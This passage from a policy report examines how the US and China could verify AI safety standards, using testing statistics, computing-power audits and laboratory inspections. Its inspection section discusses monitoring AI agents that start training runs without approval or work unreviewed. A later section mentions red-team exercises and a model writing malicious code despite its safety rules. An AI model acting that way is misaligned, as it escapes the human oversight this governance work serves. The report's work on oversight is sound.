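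Testing could still be useful despite these results. The institutes deliberately varied things that a standard could fix in advance, to find out what changes a score. Vij and colleagues also repeated their English test three times and their Japanese test twice, and judged the results consistent enough to use a single run. The network has since agreed that evaluators should report their uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, which covers settings and scoring. American and Chinese testers could adopt similar rules, though they would have more reason than these ten members to suspect each other when scores differed.

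### When two honest testers disagree

Suppose a standard requires agents to behave safely on at least 90 per cent of tasks, and a particular model's true rate is 92 per cent. An American and a Chinese institute each test it on 156 tasks, chosen at random from the same large pool. The standard error, a measure of how far a score typically strays from the true rate by chance, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

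where *p* is the true rate and *n* is the number of tasks. Here it is √(0.92 × 0.08/156), or about 2.2 percentage points. The model complies with the standard by only 2 points, so either institute could easily fail it.

| Tasks per institute | Chance that a given institute fails the model | Chance that the two institutes disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 156 | 18% | 30% |
| 624 | 4% | 7% |
| 1,560 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

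With 156 tasks, the institutes would reach opposite verdicts nearly a third of the time, even if both ran the test correctly. Ten times as many tasks would almost eliminate these disagreements for this model, but people would have to grade ten times as many results. A model closer to the pass mark would need an even larger test.

Adding more tasks won't make the institutes' scores agree if they grade differently. Suppose that on 4 per cent of tasks the agent starts something harmful and then stops to ask a question. If the American institute counts this as safe and the Chinese institute doesn't, their scores will settle at 92 and 88 per cent however many tasks they add, and the model will pass only the American test.

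An agreement could allow for chance by requiring a breach to be reported only when the score is well below the pass mark. With 156 tasks, the institutes might report a breach only if the model behaved safely on 133 or fewer, or about 85 per cent. A model whose true rate was exactly 90 per cent would then be wrongly reported about 4 per cent of the time. But a model with a true rate of 88 per cent, which does break the rule, would go unreported more than four times in five. It might be better to follow any score near the pass mark with a larger joint test, using agreed graders, and to base penalties only on that test.

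### From public laws to private laboratories

Checking becomes harder, and exposes more secrets, as a standard moves from what a country publishes to what its developers do in private.

| What a country wants to check | Evidence it could get | What the evidence would miss | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and company safety policies | Published texts | Whether anyone follows them | None |
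| Released models | Its own test results | Models that developers keep to themselves | Few, but tests may reveal dangerous abilities |
| Tests by outside evaluators | Scores, methods and logs | Whatever the developer didn't show the evaluator | Some details of unreleased models |
| Computing power | Chip sales, electricity use, satellite images | What developers do with the chips | Size and location of data centres |
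| Training and internal use | Inspections, work logs and code | Projects outside the inspected companies | Potentially almost everything |

Published laws are easy to check, as Trager argues. They can show whether two countries have promised the same thing, but they don't prove that either country enforces them. Dossier compares an AI agreement with the Paris climate accord, under which the United States promised early cuts in emissions while China's promise allowed its emissions to rise until about 2030. Dossier's complaint is about unequal terms, which were public at the time and which better inspection would not have changed.

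Released models are the easiest things to test independently. American officials can download an open Chinese model and test it without China's permission, as CAISI has done. The leading American models are closed, so Chinese officials can at best send them questions and read the answers. They can't examine the models' parameters. Testing a released model comes too late to prevent its release, but it can show that the developer broke a rule, which may make other developers more careful.

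Testing before release requires the developer to give someone access, so much depends on who that is. Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in a test is different from being able to run one independently. In the 2025 agent exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them and supplied the grading instructions. The published records don't show whether Kenya could have repeated the test itself.

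China would be in a similar position if it contributed questions to a joint test and an American laboratory reported the scores. Beijing would have little reason to believe a good result, especially if the developer had hired the auditor, as companies are doing under the White House accord. Each country's testers would need to run the model themselves, or both governments could accept an evaluator from a third country. Singapore is an obvious candidate because it led much of the network's testing and has working relations with both powers. Its evaluators would have to share detailed logs as well as scores, since a misnamed file can't be detected from a score alone.

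Auditors can count computing power without looking at a model. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so auditors could compare those companies' sales records with the number of chips in declared data centres. Trager's plan to collect data from cloud companies works in a similar way. These records would help check compliance with a standard that required a licence for large training runs, but they would not show whether a developer had tested if its model could help with biological weapons.

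The count would also have to be very accurate, because a small share of missing chips could be enough for a very large training run. Suppose suppliers' records show that a country has received a million advanced chips, and auditors can account for 93 per cent of them. The other 70,000 might be broken, in storage or in use. At the chip speed assumed earlier for Trager's 2023 thresholds, together they could perform 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for the most advanced models, in about 41 days.

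### Could inspectors verify a slowdown?

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a commentary by Choussat and Khoja in AI Frontiers, makes the strongest claim that governments could already check what happens inside a laboratory. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could enter buildings, question staff, and read messages, code, work logs and records of computer use, but not change anything. Most AI companies already keep such records, so inspectors would need permission more than new technology.

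With that access, inspectors could check limits on recursive self-improvement that nobody could check from outside. They could see how long AI agents worked without human involvement, how much computing power the company gave them, and whether an agent had started a training run without approval. They could also check limits on post-training, the later stage of training that improves particular skills. A rule might allow training that makes a model harder to misuse but forbid training that makes it much more capable. Inspectors could read the training material to see which skills it covered, but they would also have to measure how much the model had improved, which would raise the problems of grading and chance again.

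The drawback is that a rival's inspectors would see how the company builds its models. Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies already leak secrets, because employees change jobs, publish research and share discoveries widely inside the company, and foreign governments can spy on these companies. This is partly true, but a spy may get only part of a method, and late, while an inspector with permission to read the code could get all of it the same week. That difference would matter a lot to a company that had spent billions of dollars on a small lead.

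Choussat and Khoja also point to the inspectors who counted American and Russian nuclear warheads by hand. Those inspectors could count a warhead without learning how to build one, and under the New START treaty of 2010 the host country could cover its warheads during an inspection. AI inspectors would need similar protections, such as a tool that confirms how a company used its chips without revealing the model. Choussat and Khoja accept that such tools are not yet reliable enough to withstand a determined government, and would start with human inspectors while developing the tools during the slowdown.

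Dossier takes the opposite view, arguing that satellites can't observe AI progress as they can observe emissions, and that no inspectors could check companies across a country as large and authoritarian as China. It overstates the first point, because large data centres use a lot of electricity and are visible from above, though satellites can't see what they are computing. Inspectors also wouldn't need to search all of China, since only a few companies there build frontier models. But the objection is strong on access, because inspectors would need the Chinese government to keep letting them in.

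The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Choussat and Khoja describe what inspectors could find if both governments gave them full access, while Dossier assumes that China never would. Neither government has publicly offered such access. Choussat and Khoja think a domestic crisis could change this quickly. That is possible, but the quality of the inspections can't show whether this political prediction is right. Even full access to companies would not cover a project run by a defence ministry, which auditors might detect only by noticing that chips were missing.

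Both arguments are about limits on development, so they apply to only some of the standards a joint body might write. The claim that nobody can verify China's behaviour is a weak objection to a safety test for released models, because American testers could run the test themselves. Laboratory inspections would be useful for enforcing a limit on recursive self-improvement, but only if the limit was precise. For example, an inspector can check compliance with a rule that no agent may work for more than eight hours without human review, but not with a promise to develop AI at a responsible pace.

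### Sharing tests without sharing rules

The two countries could also exchange information without promising to limit anything. Castro (2025), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, recommends this in the China Daily article *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*. Under the proposal, the countries would share test methods and incident data while keeping their own laws.

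Castro would limit this to dangers that cross borders. China can deal with a self-driving car crash in Shenzhen under its own law, but a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon endangers Americans wherever its developer is based. He adds that a serious accident in either country could lead other governments to impose their own duplicate tests on both countries' products. His precedent is the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists worked together on reactor safety and securing nuclear material while their governments remained rivals.

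Researchers would first record incidents, such as a model writing malicious code despite its safety rules, and compare how their tests had missed them. Later they could hold joint exercises to try to make models misbehave, under academic or international arrangements that protect companies' intellectual property. They could also study how to detect leaked models and stop people from removing safeguards.

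Castro says none of this requires trust. That is nearly right for test methods, because a laboratory can check whether a method works, but it is less true of incidents. If China reported three in a year, American officials couldn't tell whether there had really been thirty, and Chinese officials would have the same doubt about an American report. Still, a dishonest report would do less damage here than under a binding limit, because neither country would have given up a capability in return for it. Developers could ignore the test results, as they could under MacCarthy and Schonander's plan.

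The results of a joint test could be as sensitive as its questions. If researchers found a reliable way to make a model give instructions for a pathogen, both governments would learn it, and so would anyone who obtained the report. In February 2026, the institutes' network was still debating how much evaluators should disclose. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute has since argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold the most sensitive material, including test questions about weapons and hacking, and techniques for defeating a model's safeguards.

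This makes checking harder, because a government that doubts a result needs the details to repeat the test. For weapons, the two countries may have to accept less certainty in exchange for more secrecy. Hacking tests are a safer place to start. CAISI has published the software that the network used for its harder set of puzzles, and the puzzles are also public, so they would suit the comparison suggested earlier, in which each side tests the same open model separately. Both governments would then know how far apart their scores were, and why, before either attached a penalty to a score.
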